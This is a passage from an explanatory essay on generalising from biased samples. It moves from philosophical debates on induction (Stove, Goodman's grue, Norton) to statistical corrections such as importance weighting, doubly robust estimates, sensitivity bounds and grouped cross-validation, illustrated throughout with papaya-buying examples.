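The essay *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* finds a similar gap by a different argument. It proves that the inference is sound for someone who has excellent reasons to believe that each typical sample is as likely to be theirs as each untypical one. This can be true even if the person has no choice of sample. For example, a tube holds 100 white balls in single file, and someone paints one of them black, choosing its position at random. A person who can reach only the ball at one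 end should still be 99% confident that it is white, because chance decided where the black ball went.

The essay uses the tube to defend Stove against the complaint that no sample can include the future. It also shows what would make a single month's fruit a trustworthy sample. If good and bad fruit were scattered over the stalls and months by chance, it would not matter which stall and month the buyer got. But rain affects every stall at once and lasts for months.

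Someone who doesn't know how the balls or the papayas were arranged has to fall back on the principle of indifference, which says to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. A buyer who treats every subset as equally likely is over 99% confident that the sample is typical. One who gives equal chances to "the month makes a big difference" and "it does not" can be at most about 50% confident. (The essay's own example is an omnipotent demon who may have rigged the sample.) The essay expresses doubt that anyone can justify choosing the first list over the second without relying on the same principle again, and so suggests that the argument fails, without claiming to have refuted it.

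### Grue emeralds and basty papayas

In 1955 Nelson Goodman raised a problem that affects even a sample with no exceptions. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, because it was examined before midnight, also grue. If the pattern "all observed emeralds have been so, therefore the next will be" is a good one, it supports two conflicting forecasts. An emerald first examined tomorrow will be green, and it will also be grue, which means blue.

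No emerald has to change colour for this, since "grue" sorts emeralds by colour and date together. The mention of a time in its definition is not a good reason to reject the word. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, point out that some useful conclusions also concern places or times, such as what share of a group was born in France. They add that for someone who perceives the world in terms of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before midnight, green after), the definition of "green" would have to mention a time.

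The problem is more than wordplay, as papayas show. A papaya is "basty" if it is tasty and picked before the rains, or bad and picked after they began. In a dry-season notebook, 90% of the soft papayas are tasty, and those same papayas are basty. Projecting "tasty" to the wet season gives a forecast that 90% of soft papayas will be tasty, while projecting "basty" gives 10%. In the example used throughout, the true figure is 30%, so the forecast from the ordinary word is off by 60 points and the one from the contrived word by only 20.

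This is a problem for Williams, because his count of subsets applies to both words. Whether a papaya is basty is as definite as whether it is tasty, so more than 99.8% of all subsets of 1,000 also match the whole year's crop in their share of basty fruit. Yet the notebook cannot be typical in both respects. Suppose the growers pick half of the year's soft fruit before the rains. Every papaya from the other half is either tasty or basty, but not both. The two shares for the whole year must therefore add up to 140%, so they cannot both be close to 90%. Counting subsets does not show in which respect the sample is untypical. Peden notes that David Armstrong raised this difficulty for Williams's version of the argument, and that Stove avoided it only by excluding words like "grue" without explaining why.

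Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, turns this into a general objection. Whenever a sample comes from a predetermined interval smaller than the one the population covers, someone can define a grue-like word that changes its meaning at the edge of the sampled interval. However large the sample is, it fits the ordinary word and the grue-like word equally well. The interval can be a period or a region, so the objection applies both to the buyer's one month and to their one stall.

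A sample spread over the whole year avoids this particular problem. It would contain both dry-season and wet-season fruit, 60% of it tasty and 80% of it basty, and both figures would be right for the year, so they would not conflict.

Someone could still define a grue-like word by membership of the sample itself, and Thorn and Schurz show why such words fail. In computer simulations, they drew 100 objects at random from 10,000. For an ordinary property, the share in the sample was on average within four percentage points of the share in the whole, whatever that share was. For the grue-like version (having the property and being in the sample, or lacking it and being outside), the gap could be as large as 99 points, because drawing a different sample changes which objects are grue but not which are green.

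Thorn and Schurz's defence of "green" requires that the sample be random and that taking it not change the objects, as squeezing might change a papaya. Campbell and Franklin hold that randomness is unnecessary, so Thorn and Schurz answer Goodman with a condition that the Williams-Stove argument was meant to do without. The buyer at one stall does not have a random sample.

### Norton's demand for facts

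If the same pattern of inference can support opposite forecasts, perhaps something other than the pattern makes an inference good. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher John Norton compares two inferences of the same form, "Some men are mortal, therefore all men are mortal" and "Some men are Greeks, therefore all men are Greeks". What we know about biology makes the first reasonable, but no similar biological fact supports the second. Norton concludes that "All induction is local", meaning that every good induction gets its justification from facts about its subject.

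Norton's favourite case is Marie Curie, who prepared a tiny amount of radium chloride, saw that its crystals were like those of barium chloride and concluded that this was true of all radium chloride. A few specks were enough because each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, as mineralogists had spent a century establishing. In *Author's responses*, written after a critic examined the case, Norton (2020) restricted Curie's conclusion to samples prepared under comparable conditions, since heat, impurities or the speed of evaporation might produce other crystals.

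The buyer's notebook can therefore be good evidence for some conclusions and poor evidence for others. Finding sugar in a few papayas from one stall is good reason to expect sugar in papayas everywhere, because fruits of one species have much the same chemistry. But their sugar content depends on weather, soil and ripeness, so no comparable fact justifies expecting 90% of papayas to be tasty in October because 90% were tasty in March. Norton would say that this inference is unwarranted until somebody finds such a fact, and that tasting more fruit in March would not help.

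Norton's critics doubt that people need a specific fact to justify every generalization from a sample. Baker (2020), in *Schemas for induction*, argues that general patterns of inference can be useful even if they have exceptions. According to Norton, Baker compares them to the rule that lightning strikes the tallest object, which people can follow until they have a reason not to. Norton answers that a default makes sense only if it usually works, and that generalizing whatever is true of a sample usually fails. Curie's crystals were also in Paris, and she had made them, but nobody would conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris or that she made all of it.

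This answer is only partly fair to Baker, since nobody proposes to generalise from every description that happens to fit. The default would do much better if it were restricted to sensible descriptions. But choosing those takes knowledge of the subject, which is Norton's point. And "soft papayas are tasty" sounds sensible but still fails in the rainy season.

Richard Dawid raised a harder case, in which there seem to be no relevant facts. In a version that Peden discusses, a particle sits on top of a perfectly smooth dome, and the accepted physics says only that it may slide down at any time and in any direction. In 20,000 trials it slides after exactly 16.8 seconds. It seems reasonable to expect the same in the next trial. Norton replies that if we remain certain that the physics is complete, the trials give us no reason to expect it. Peden thinks that Norton can accept the inference, because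 there is a relevant fact. The trials are finite in number, and well over 99% of the possible sets of 20,000 resemble the full set of trials to within one percentage point.

Peden answers by fitting the Williams-Stove argument into Norton's theory as one licence among many, which any evidence of biased sampling can cancel. Peden also notes that Norton has never explicitly required ruling out such bias beforehand, and that the theory still lacks an account of what cancels a licence. Neither theory has a worked-out answer for a buyer who wants to know how much buying from a single stall should count against a sample.

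The facts that justify trusting a sample come from other samples. Before Curie could rely on a single preparation, someone had to examine many crystals and trust that sample. Henderson describes this as a chain of inductions, each relying on a different fact. Norton believes that the chain ends harmlessly, while others think that Hume's problem remains. A buyer who wants to know whether rain spoils papayas can ask people who have eaten them for several years, but is then relying on their samples.

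### What the buyer should do

On Campbell and Franklin's view, the buyer may trust the notebook as a guide to more fruit from the same stall in the same month, unless something about the stall is suspicious. For other months or other parts of the island, the buyer has reasons for doubt and should be less confident. Campbell and Franklin recommend deliberately including different groups in a sample once experience shows that the groups differ, as pollsters do with suburbs.

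Ambrose and the other critics would want the buyer to select papayas by a method that gives every possible sample the same chance, and to draw no conclusion about the island until then. Indurkhya believes that an induction can be justified only within a person's existing theories, so the buyer should state which theory of papayas makes March a guide to October. Norton would ask for a fact that makes March a guide to October. *A Material Theory of Induction*, where Norton first set out this view, recommends controlling the risk of an induction by investigating the facts behind it, which here means finding out whether taste depends on the month and the stall.

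The different views lead to much the same advice for this buyer, which is to taste fruit from other months and other stalls and not to rely on the notebook for the whole year. On any of these views, the Delphi-Facebook survey's error on vaccination is also a reason to doubt its answers to other questions.

Campbell and Franklin disagree with Norton about a buyer who knows nothing about fruit. Campbell and Franklin would let this buyer expect 90% of soft papayas to be tasty all year round, while Norton would say that the notebook does not yet support any figure for October. If the buyer only wants a papaya for lunch, Campbell and Franklin's advice is more useful, because a bad papaya costs little and would give the buyer a reason to doubt the figure. Their advice is much riskier for a shopkeeper ordering a year's supply, who will have paid for all the fruit before the first watery papaya arrives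 and could easily have asked a grower about the rains beforehand.

Norton's rule is also safer for anyone who works from other people's records, because a hidden bias, as on the two islands, gives the analyst no reason to doubt the sample.

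## Correcting a biased sample by weighting

A buyer who has tasted fruit in both seasons may still have tasted it in the wrong proportions. Suppose the notebook lists 800 dry-season papayas and 200 wet-season ones, but next year's shopping will be split evenly between the seasons. The buyer can correct the mismatch by giving each wet-season papaya a weight above one and each dry-season papaya a weight below one. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this method, importance weighting, for covariate shift in 2000.

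### The derivation and an example

Let P_S be the distribution that produced the sample, P_T the target distribution, and L(x, y) a loss that is 1 if the rule gets the papaya wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The input x includes the season. If the link from x to y is the same in both distributions, then

target error = Σ P_T(x) × P(y | x) × L(x, y)

= Σ P_S(x) × P(y | x) × [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] × L(x, y)

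= the average of w(x) × L(x, y) over P_S, with w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by P_S(x). The ratio w(x), called the importance weight, is how many times as common a kind of fruit is in the target as in the sample. Here it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for dry-season fruit and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for wet-season fruit.

The rule "soft means tasty" gets 14% of dry-season papayas wrong and 50% of wet-season ones, which makes 112 and 100 errors in this notebook:

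unweighted: (112 + 100) / 1,000 = 21.2%

weighted: (112 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 32%

The weighted figure is the rule's true error over a year with equal seasons. It is less precise, because 200 papayas now determine half of the answer. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

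The estimate is typically off by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 papayas drawn at random from the target. (Both figures treat the papayas as independent. If all 200 wet-season papayas grew in one wet season, the estimate is less reliable than that.)

Weights can also change which rule looks best. Suppose an assistant will do the shopping and can judge fruit only by softness. In the raw notebook 78% of soft fruit is tasty, and after weighting 60%, so the assistant should still buy it. But if 90% of the shopping falls in the wet season, the weighted share drops to 36% and the assistant should buy nothing, which has an error of 30%, compared with 46% for buying soft fruit. *Stratified Learning* cites Shimodaira's result that weighted fitting approaches the rule with the lowest target error as the sample grows. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024)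 explains that the same weights, applied to held-out tests, correct the bias in choosing between models.

### What has to be true for the weights to work

The buyer can correct for season only if they recorded it. Without that data, the only available weights are based on softness, and they all equal 1 because 60% of the fruit is soft in both seasons. The estimate therefore stays at 21.2%, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

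The sample must also overlap with the target. The fewer wet-season papayas there are, the more each one has to count:

| Wet-season papayas out of 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | undefined | – |

The last row has no wet-season data to weight. The buyer could drop the wet season from the calculation and report 14%, but that figure would apply only to the rest of the year.

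Finally, papayas with the same recorded features must be as likely to be tasty in the coming year as they were in the sample. Suppose the 200 wet-season papayas came from a mild year, when 50% of the soft fruit was tasty instead of 30%. The rule's wet-season error in the notebook is then 38%, and weighting gives an estimated yearly error of 26%, but the error in the coming year will be 32%. The estimate is too low because the labels are out of date, even though the weights are correct.

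### When the model is already right

A buyer doesn't need weights to find the best rule if the rule can depend on the season. Weighting gives all soft dry-season papayas the same weight, so it cannot change which label is more likely among them. The same is true for the wet season. The best rule for each season therefore doesn't depend on the mix of seasons in the target.

Weighting helps when the model is misspecified, meaning that none of the rules it can express matches the true link. If the model can express the true link, an unweighted fit finds it, given enough data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) describes this general result, which goes back to Shimodaira and agrees with Storkey's point about covariate shift.

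In that case, weighting only reduces precision. In both seasons, 20% of firm papayas are tasty, so the buyer can estimate this share from all 400 firm papayas in the notebook. Weighting them by season gives the same estimate on average but reduces the effective sample size to 256. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) prove a version of this for linear models in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. When the model is correct, the unweighted fit has the lowest expected error on the target among all the weighted fits they consider and all averages of them.

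Weighting matters less for flexible models because they can come closer to the true link. But Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that if a flexible model still cannot express the link, then without weighting it settles on the best approximation for the training mix. The evidence for neural networks is mixed. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a network early in training. The effect faded once the network had separated the two classes, because a network that gets every training example right has few errors left to reweight.

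Even a buyer with the right rule needs weights to estimate the rule's error from a biased sample. For early picking, weighting soft fruit by 1/3 and firm fruit by 2 gives the true error of 18% from the dry-season notebook: 0.06 × 1/3 + 0.08 × 2 = 0.18.

### Large weights and badly estimated weights

With a small sample, full weighting can be worse than partial weighting. A common compromise raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that λ = 0 means no weighting and λ = 1 full weighting. Here is what it does to the estimated error of "soft means tasty" when a fifth of the sample is wet-season fruit and the true figure is 32%:

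| Weighting | Average estimate | Typical error with 20 papayas | Typical error with 1,000 papayas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 21.2% | 13.8 points | 10.9 points |
| Partial (λ = 0.5) | 26.0% | 11.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Full (λ = 1) | 32.0% | 13.2 points | 1.9 points |

With 20 papayas, full weighting puts half of the weight on four of them, and partial weighting is the best of the three. With 1,000, full weighting is best by a wide margin. The best λ depends on things the buyer doesn't know, such as how far off the unweighted estimate is. Zhang and colleagues therefore average fits with many values of λ instead of choosing one. In their simulations and one real dataset, averaging often predicted better than methods that pick a single value.

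Some weights are large without helping to reduce bias. Suppose 80% of the buyer's papayas came in baskets and 20% in bags, while the target is half and half, and the container has nothing to do with taste or season. Weighting by container as well as season cuts the effective sample size from 640 to about 410 and removes no further bias. Jiao, Kang and colleagues try to avoid this in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) by first learning a small set of features that predict the label, then weighting only by those. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. It can fail if the first step discards information that matters in the target.

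A buyer with one column can count how common each kind of fruit is. With dozens of columns, analysts usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell sample cases from target cases and converting its odds into weights. Each weight is the ratio of how common a case is in the target to how common it is in the sample. This ratio may have no upper limit, which makes it hard to estimate. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) first estimate a different ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of sample and target. With an equal mixture, this ratio can't exceed 2, and a weight of 50 becomes 1.96. They cap the estimate before converting it back to a weight, because the conversion magnifies small errors. An estimate of 1.96 converts to a weight of 49, and 1.97 to 66. They prove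 that the method learns at close to the best possible rate, provided that the number of unlabelled cases grows fast enough relative to the number of labelled ones.

*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a method that does not model the weights. It matches each target case to the most similar sample case, then weights each sample case in proportion to its number of matches. The method is simple, but it also needs overlap. If the notebook contained no wet-season fruit, the method would match every wet-season papaya to a dry-season one of the same softness and estimate the error at 14%.

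### Doubly robust estimates

Another way to guard against bad weights is to combine them with a second model, g(x), which predicts the loss for each kind of fruit:

estimate = average of g(x) over the target + average of w(x) × (L − g(x)) over the sample

The first part applies the predictions to unlabelled target fruit, and the second uses the labelled sample to correct them. The corrections average zero if g is right, whatever the weights are, and they remove the error in g if the weights are right. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because only one of g and the weights has to be right.

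It also helps when both are somewhat wrong. Let a crude model predict an error of 14% in the dry season and 40% in the wet, where the truth is 50%. Used alone, it gives a yearly error of 27%. Let the estimated weights be 0.7 and 2.2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5. Used alone, they give 29.8%. The combined estimate is

0.27 + 0.2 × 2.2 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 31.4%

The remaining error of 0.6 points is the product of the two mistakes and the share of wet-season fruit: 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.2.

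*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves a guarantee of this form for a rule fitted to a limited sample. The rule's excess error on the target is at most a multiple of the error in the weights times the error in the second model, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. The theorem assumes that the set of rules contains the true link, and in that case an unweighted fit would also eventually succeed. So it doesn't show how much the method helps when weighting is most needed.

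Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust estimate to predict how a model will perform in a new hospital. They weight each labelled patient to account for both the difference between the hospitals and the chance that a doctor ordered the test that reveals the label. In one experiment, they simulated outcomes for real patients from American intensive-care units, so that they knew the true error. Their estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital, while methods that corrected only one of the two problems could be far from the true error.

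They also broke each premise in turn in simulated data. Their estimate remained fairly accurate when overlap was poor. When an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, or the link changed between hospitals, every method they compared became more biased as the violation grew. Both models in a doubly robust estimate are fitted to the recorded columns, so a missing column can bias both.

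### Putting a limit on hidden selection

If selection depends on something nobody recorded, no weights can be known to be right. But an analyst can assume a limit on how strong the hidden selection is and choose the rule that does best in the worst case within that limit. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, express the limit as a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. With s = 1 for a case that enters the sample,

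1/Γ ≤ P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

The recorded features may affect selection to any degree, but Γ limits how much further the label can affect it. When Γ = 1, the label has no further effect, so labels are missing at random. By Bayes' rule, this limit also keeps each label's share in the target within a factor of Γ of its share in the sample, among fruit with the same recorded features.

Take the stall where five out of six soft papayas on display are tasty. If Γ is 2, bad fruit can be at most twice as common in the whole crop as on display, or one third instead of one sixth. At least 67% of the soft crop is then tasty. The last column gives the forecast that keeps the worst possible average squared error as low as possible:

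| Γ | Lowest possible share of tasty fruit | Highest possible share | Safest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 92% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 97% | 50% |

The seller in the earlier example displayed 60% of all soft papayas but only 20% of the bad ones, so the right value is 3 and the worst case actually holds. For a seller who displays everything, the right value is 1, and a buyer who used 3 would give excellent fruit only an even chance of being good.

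When the label is a number instead of a category, the method weights the losses for each input. With Γ = 3, it multiplies the largest quarter of them by three and the rest by one third. The rule that minimises this weighted loss is somewhat less accurate on typical cases but avoids the largest errors.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on 19,571 intensive-care patients, predicting length of stay from 20 measurements made on the first day. They biased the training sample by making selection depend on length of stay. As Γ rose, the error fell on the original patients but rose on the biased sample.

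Their second test used a survey with a real bias. They trained models on 2021 answers to the Household Pulse survey, which had a response rate of 2–10%, to predict scores for anxiety and depression. They tested the models on 423,807 people from a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Increasing Γ again reduced the error on the target up to a point, after which the error rose. The telephone survey is an imperfect standard because more than half of the people contacted didn't respond, and the researchers had to use a formula to convert its answers to the Household Pulse scale.

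### Risk scores and what caseworkers know

Agencies that help homeless people often use a risk score to decide whom to house first. The score should predict what will happen to someone without help, but the records show this only for people who received none. If caseworkers housed people who mentioned troubles that weren't in their files, those left without housing were better off than their files suggest, and a score learned from them underestimates the risk.

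*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by assuming that the true odds that a person receives no help differ from the odds estimated from the file by at most a factor of Γ. Sahoo and colleagues limit a ratio of probabilities instead, so a value chosen for one method can't simply be reused in the other. For example, the fruit seller never holds back a tasty soft papaya, so the odds of display for such fruit are infinite, and no finite Γ on the odds scale would cover him.

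Edmonds and colleagues also exclude worst cases that conflict with other knowledge. The reweighted people must resemble the whole population in their recorded features, and caseworkers' private knowledge must, on average, have helped them favour people at greater risk.

They tested the method on 15 standard datasets with 1,500 training cases each, repeating every experiment 15 times. They invented the decisions about who received help and let them depend on the outcome, which the learner couldn't see for those who were helped. The table gives the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies, in percentage points. The column headings compare two people with identical files, one of whom would do well without help and one badly:

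| Method | Same odds of receiving no help | Odds differ 7.4 times | Odds differ 55 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes known | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weighting by recorded features | 6.1 | 14.6 | 25.3 |
| Doubly robust | 6.6 | 13.9 | 23.5 |
| Worst case, Γ = 2.7 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| Worst case, Γ = 7.4 | 10.9 | 12.1 | 17.7 |
| Worst case, Γ = 55 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 16.7 |

With the strongest hidden factor, the new method reduced the gap by 29% compared with the doubly robust estimate. When nothing was hidden, using Γ = 7.4 nearly doubled the gap compared with ordinary weighting. The two extra conditions helped in most settings, but in the last column an earlier worst-case method without them did slightly better, at 16.3. Even the best method's scores in that column were only about 1% better than giving everyone a risk of one half, measured by the likelihood of the observed outcomes.

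### Omitted variables in language models

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to text. A factor may be absent from the text, such as who wrote it, or it may be in the text but get lost when a model turns the words into numbers. Their limit is added to a doubly robust estimate:

worst-case loss = doubly robust estimate + strength × σ × ν

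The values of σ and ν come from the data. The first measures how poorly the available information predicts the loss, and the second is larger when the weights vary more. The strength plays the role of Γ and combines how much the omitted factors would add to predicting the loss, how much they would add to the weights, and how closely the two additions are related.

One experiment estimated how well OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 would do on altered versions of competition math problems, using its results on the originals, which it had probably seen in training. Some versions had only surface changes, such as new numbers, and others required different reasoning. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both kinds, and more so for those that required different reasoning. With enough assumed strength, the worst-case estimate matched the true performance. But Lin and colleagues found that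 strength by looking at the true performance, so the match doesn't show that a user could have predicted that performance.

They also trained simple models to minimise the worst-case loss. In 100 runs on product reviews, they built the label from ten known features and hid some of them at random. The stronger the hidden features were, the more the method improved on doubly robust training. They then tried 11 values for the strength on each of two real datasets. In the first, models judged how positive a sentence sounds after training on sentences that the writers had meant to be more positive than those in the target. The gain peaked at a strength of about 0.8. In the second, models trained on Reddit had to recognise hate speech on the site Gab, and the gain peaked at about 0.06. Performance declined beyond the peak in both cases. The best values differ by a factor of 13, so there is no obvious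 default.

### Who chooses the limit?

The biased sample is not enough to calculate either Γ or Meng's correlation. In these experiments, the researchers had either created the hidden factor themselves or could check the results against labels from the target. A user normally can do neither and must choose Γ based on other evidence.

Edmonds and colleagues would leave the choice to experts in the field, who may know what caseworkers ask about but don't write down. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out some of the available information, measuring how much difference that makes, and assuming that the missing factors are about as strong. This benchmark bases the choice on data, but recorded factors may be stronger or weaker than unrecorded ones, and the benchmark can't show which.

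The buyer can also find the value of Γ at which the decision would change. In the table for the fruit stall, soft fruit is more likely to be tasty than not for any Γ below 3, so the buyer only has to judge whether a bad soft papaya could plausibly have less than a third of the average chance of reaching the display. That is easier than choosing an exact value for Γ, and someone who has worked at the stall might know the answer.

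Sometimes the buyer can put a lower bound on the share of tasty fruit just by learning how much of the crop the seller displays. If the seller displays 60% of the soft crop and 83% of that displayed fruit is tasty, then at least 0.6 × 83% = 50% of the soft crop is tasty, even if all the discarded fruit is bad. If the seller displays 95%, the share is at least 79%. Both bounds hold whatever the seller's reasons for throwing away the rest.

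## Choosing samples and tests that expose the bias

Weights and worst-case limits are ways to cope with bias in a sample that already exists. A buyer who hasn't tasted any fruit yet can choose what to taste so that there is less bias to correct. Once the tastings are recorded, the buyer can still choose a test that would reveal the bias.

### Drawing at random from the target

The safest design is to number every papaya in the target, draw numbers from a hat and taste the fruit with those numbers. Hoeffding's inequality then applies however much the seasons, sellers and soils differ. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for such a probability sample. Every item in the target must have some chance of selection, and the sampler must know that chance for the items selected. The chances can differ,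 so a buyer who gives wet-season fruit twice the chance of selection can halve its weight in the analysis. These weights are exact because the buyer set the chances.

The main difficulty in taking a random sample is reaching the fruit. About 400 papayas are enough to estimate the yearly share of tasty soft fruit to within five percentage points. But if ten stalls sell fruit all year, a random 400 will come from about 116 of the 120 combinations of stall and month. The buyer would have to visit nearly every stall nearly every month, for three or four papayas each time, and persuade the sellers to hand over fruit they had kept back. Random sampling can also be expensive. When the lender Monedo approved borrowers at random, two thirds of them defaulted. Even a random sample can't include fruit from next year's crop.

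A stratified sample is usually more precise than a simple random sample of the same number of papayas. The buyer divides the target into parts, such as seasons, and draws at random within each. If 90% of soft fruit is tasty in the dry half of the year and 30% in the wet half, the variance of a single papaya is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 over the year, but only 0.09 and 0.21 within the seasons, or 0.15 on average. Drawing 200 papayas from each season is as informative as drawing 400 × 0.24/0.15 = 640 from the year as a whole. If the seasons are alike, the buyer loses almost no precision by stratifying.

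### Spreading a fixed budget

When a random draw is impossible, the buyer can taste papayas from many seasons, sellers and places. With the earlier correlation of 0.2 within a crate, spreading 1,000 papayas over 100 crates instead of 10 raises the effective sample size from about 48 to about 357 and reduces the margin of error from 14 percentage points to 5.

More crates may cost more, though, because each one means a trip to another orchard. Suppose a trip costs as much as 25 papayas. Ten crates of 100 then cost as much as 1,250 papayas, and the same money could buy:

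| Papayas from each crate | Crates | Papayas tasted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 35 | 350 | 125 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 48 |

The best number per crate follows from a standard formula in survey sampling:

√((cost of a trip / cost of a papaya) × (1 − correlation) / correlation) = √(25 × 0.8/0.2) = 10

This assumes that the crates are a fair selection of those in the target. A buyer who tastes fruit from a hundred crates from one valley has still sampled only that valley. The buyer should also test every combination of circumstances, such as both places in both seasons. Someone who tastes valley fruit only in the dry season and coastal fruit only in the wet season can't tell whether season or place explains a difference. The season test for mandarins also had this weakness.

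### Leaving out a whole season, seller or place

When the sample covers several markets, the buyer can test the rule with a grouped split. This means leaving out all the fruit from one market, learning the rule from the rest and testing it on the fruit left out, then repeating this for each market.

The result can be very different from that of a random split. In the earlier example, opposite rules hold in the valley and the coastal market. Suppose the buyer's notebook has equal numbers of papayas from each and records the market. A random split gives the 15% error of the two separate rules. If the buyer holds out the coast for testing, the valley's rule is wrong about 80% of the coast's soft fruit and 90% of its firm fruit, an error of 85%. The 15% figure is correct for someone who will keep shopping at these two markets, but the 85% figure shows how badly a rule can do at a new market,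 which matters to anyone who plans to visit a third.

The split should therefore match the intended use:

| Where the buyer will use the rule | What to leave out |
|---|---|
| The same stalls in the same months | Papayas chosen at random |
| The same stalls next year | The latest year, after training only on earlier ones |
| New stalls in the same valley | Whole stalls |
| New valleys | Whole valleys |

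The number of groups limits how informative a grouped test can be. With two markets there are only two results, however many pieces of fruit the notebook lists, and a third market might resemble neither.

The split also affects which model looks best. *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (Passos, 2026) reviews neural networks for instruments such as those that use light to measure sugar in fruit. Fresh fruit is often 85–90% water, which nearly hides the sugar's signal, so a network often has to estimate sugar from small changes in the shape of a broad water band. Temperature, texture and the instrument also change that band, and fruit from one orchard and week, or scanned in one session, shares these influences. A random split puts such fruit in both the training and test sets, so a network that uses the shared influences scores better.

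Passos calls the choice of split a "hidden hyperparameter", a setting that affects the results but gets little attention. In one mango study Passos reviews, the networks that did best when tested on later periods were different from those that did best on random splits. In another, correcting the spectra beforehand seemed unnecessary until the season changed. Passos infers that much of the contradictory advice about network design may come from differences in testing. The examples make this plausible, but Passos doesn't measure how much of the disagreement the splits explain.

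### The dispute over forest maps

Ecologists have argued about random and grouped splits more than most researchers. They measure something at a limited number of places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the predictions to fill in a map. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on the weight of living trees per hectare in central Africa. Two well-known maps of forest carbon showed opposite regional patterns there, although the models behind both had done well in tests.

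One study used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries, combined into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, to train a model that predicted tree weight from 36 satellite and environmental variables. In a random split, the model explained 53% of the variation, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When the squares were divided into 44 clusters and one cluster was left out at a time, it explained only 14%, and its error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. That was barely better than predicting the average everywhere, which gave an error of 82 tonnes.

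In a further test, Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within a given distance of each test square. The share of variation the model explained fell from about 50% with no gap to about 15% at 50 kilometres and practically nothing beyond 100. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables could also predict a square's position to within about 25 kilometres. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the model identified where a square was and reproduced the values of its neighbours, much as the X-ray network identified the hospital.

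Wadoux and colleagues replied that leaving out whole regions is the wrong way to measure a map's accuracy. A map also covers places close to the training data, and a test that excludes them measures accuracy only where prediction is hardest. They argue that test points don't have to be far from every training point. If the test points are drawn at random from the map, this sampling makes their errors independent, even when neighbouring forests are alike.

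They tested this in the Amazon by treating an existing map as the truth, so that they could calculate a model's real error. Five hundred times over, they trained a model on 500 squares and compared the real error with several estimates:

| How the training squares lay | Separate random sample | Random split | Leaving out regions or neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | right on average | nearly right | too pessimistic |
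| Scattered at random | right on average | nearly right | too pessimistic |
| In clusters | right on average | too optimistic | too pessimistic |

The last row supports part of Ploton and colleagues' argument. The African inventories lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so 53% is probably too high for the whole forest. Whether 14% is too low depends on how much of the forest is near an inventory. Suppose half of it were close enough for an error of 56.5 tonnes, and the other half were so far away that the model did no better than predicting the average, with an error of 82 tonnes. The error for the whole map would then be √((56.5² + 82²)/2), or about 70 tonnes, a figure that neither split gives.

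### Making the test as hard as the use

Roberts (2017) warned that leaving out blocks can force a model to predict for conditions it has never seen, and so overstate its errors elsewhere. One answer is to choose the split based on where the model will be used. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) first measures how far each point on the map is from its nearest training point. It then tries many ways of grouping the training data and picks the one where the distances between test and training points best match those on the map. The result is an ordinary random split when the data are well spread, but the method leaves out larger groups when they are clustered. In simulations on a map of Spain and Portugal, it gave reasonably reliable error estimates for every arrangement of the samples, though the estimates were worse when the distances matched badly.

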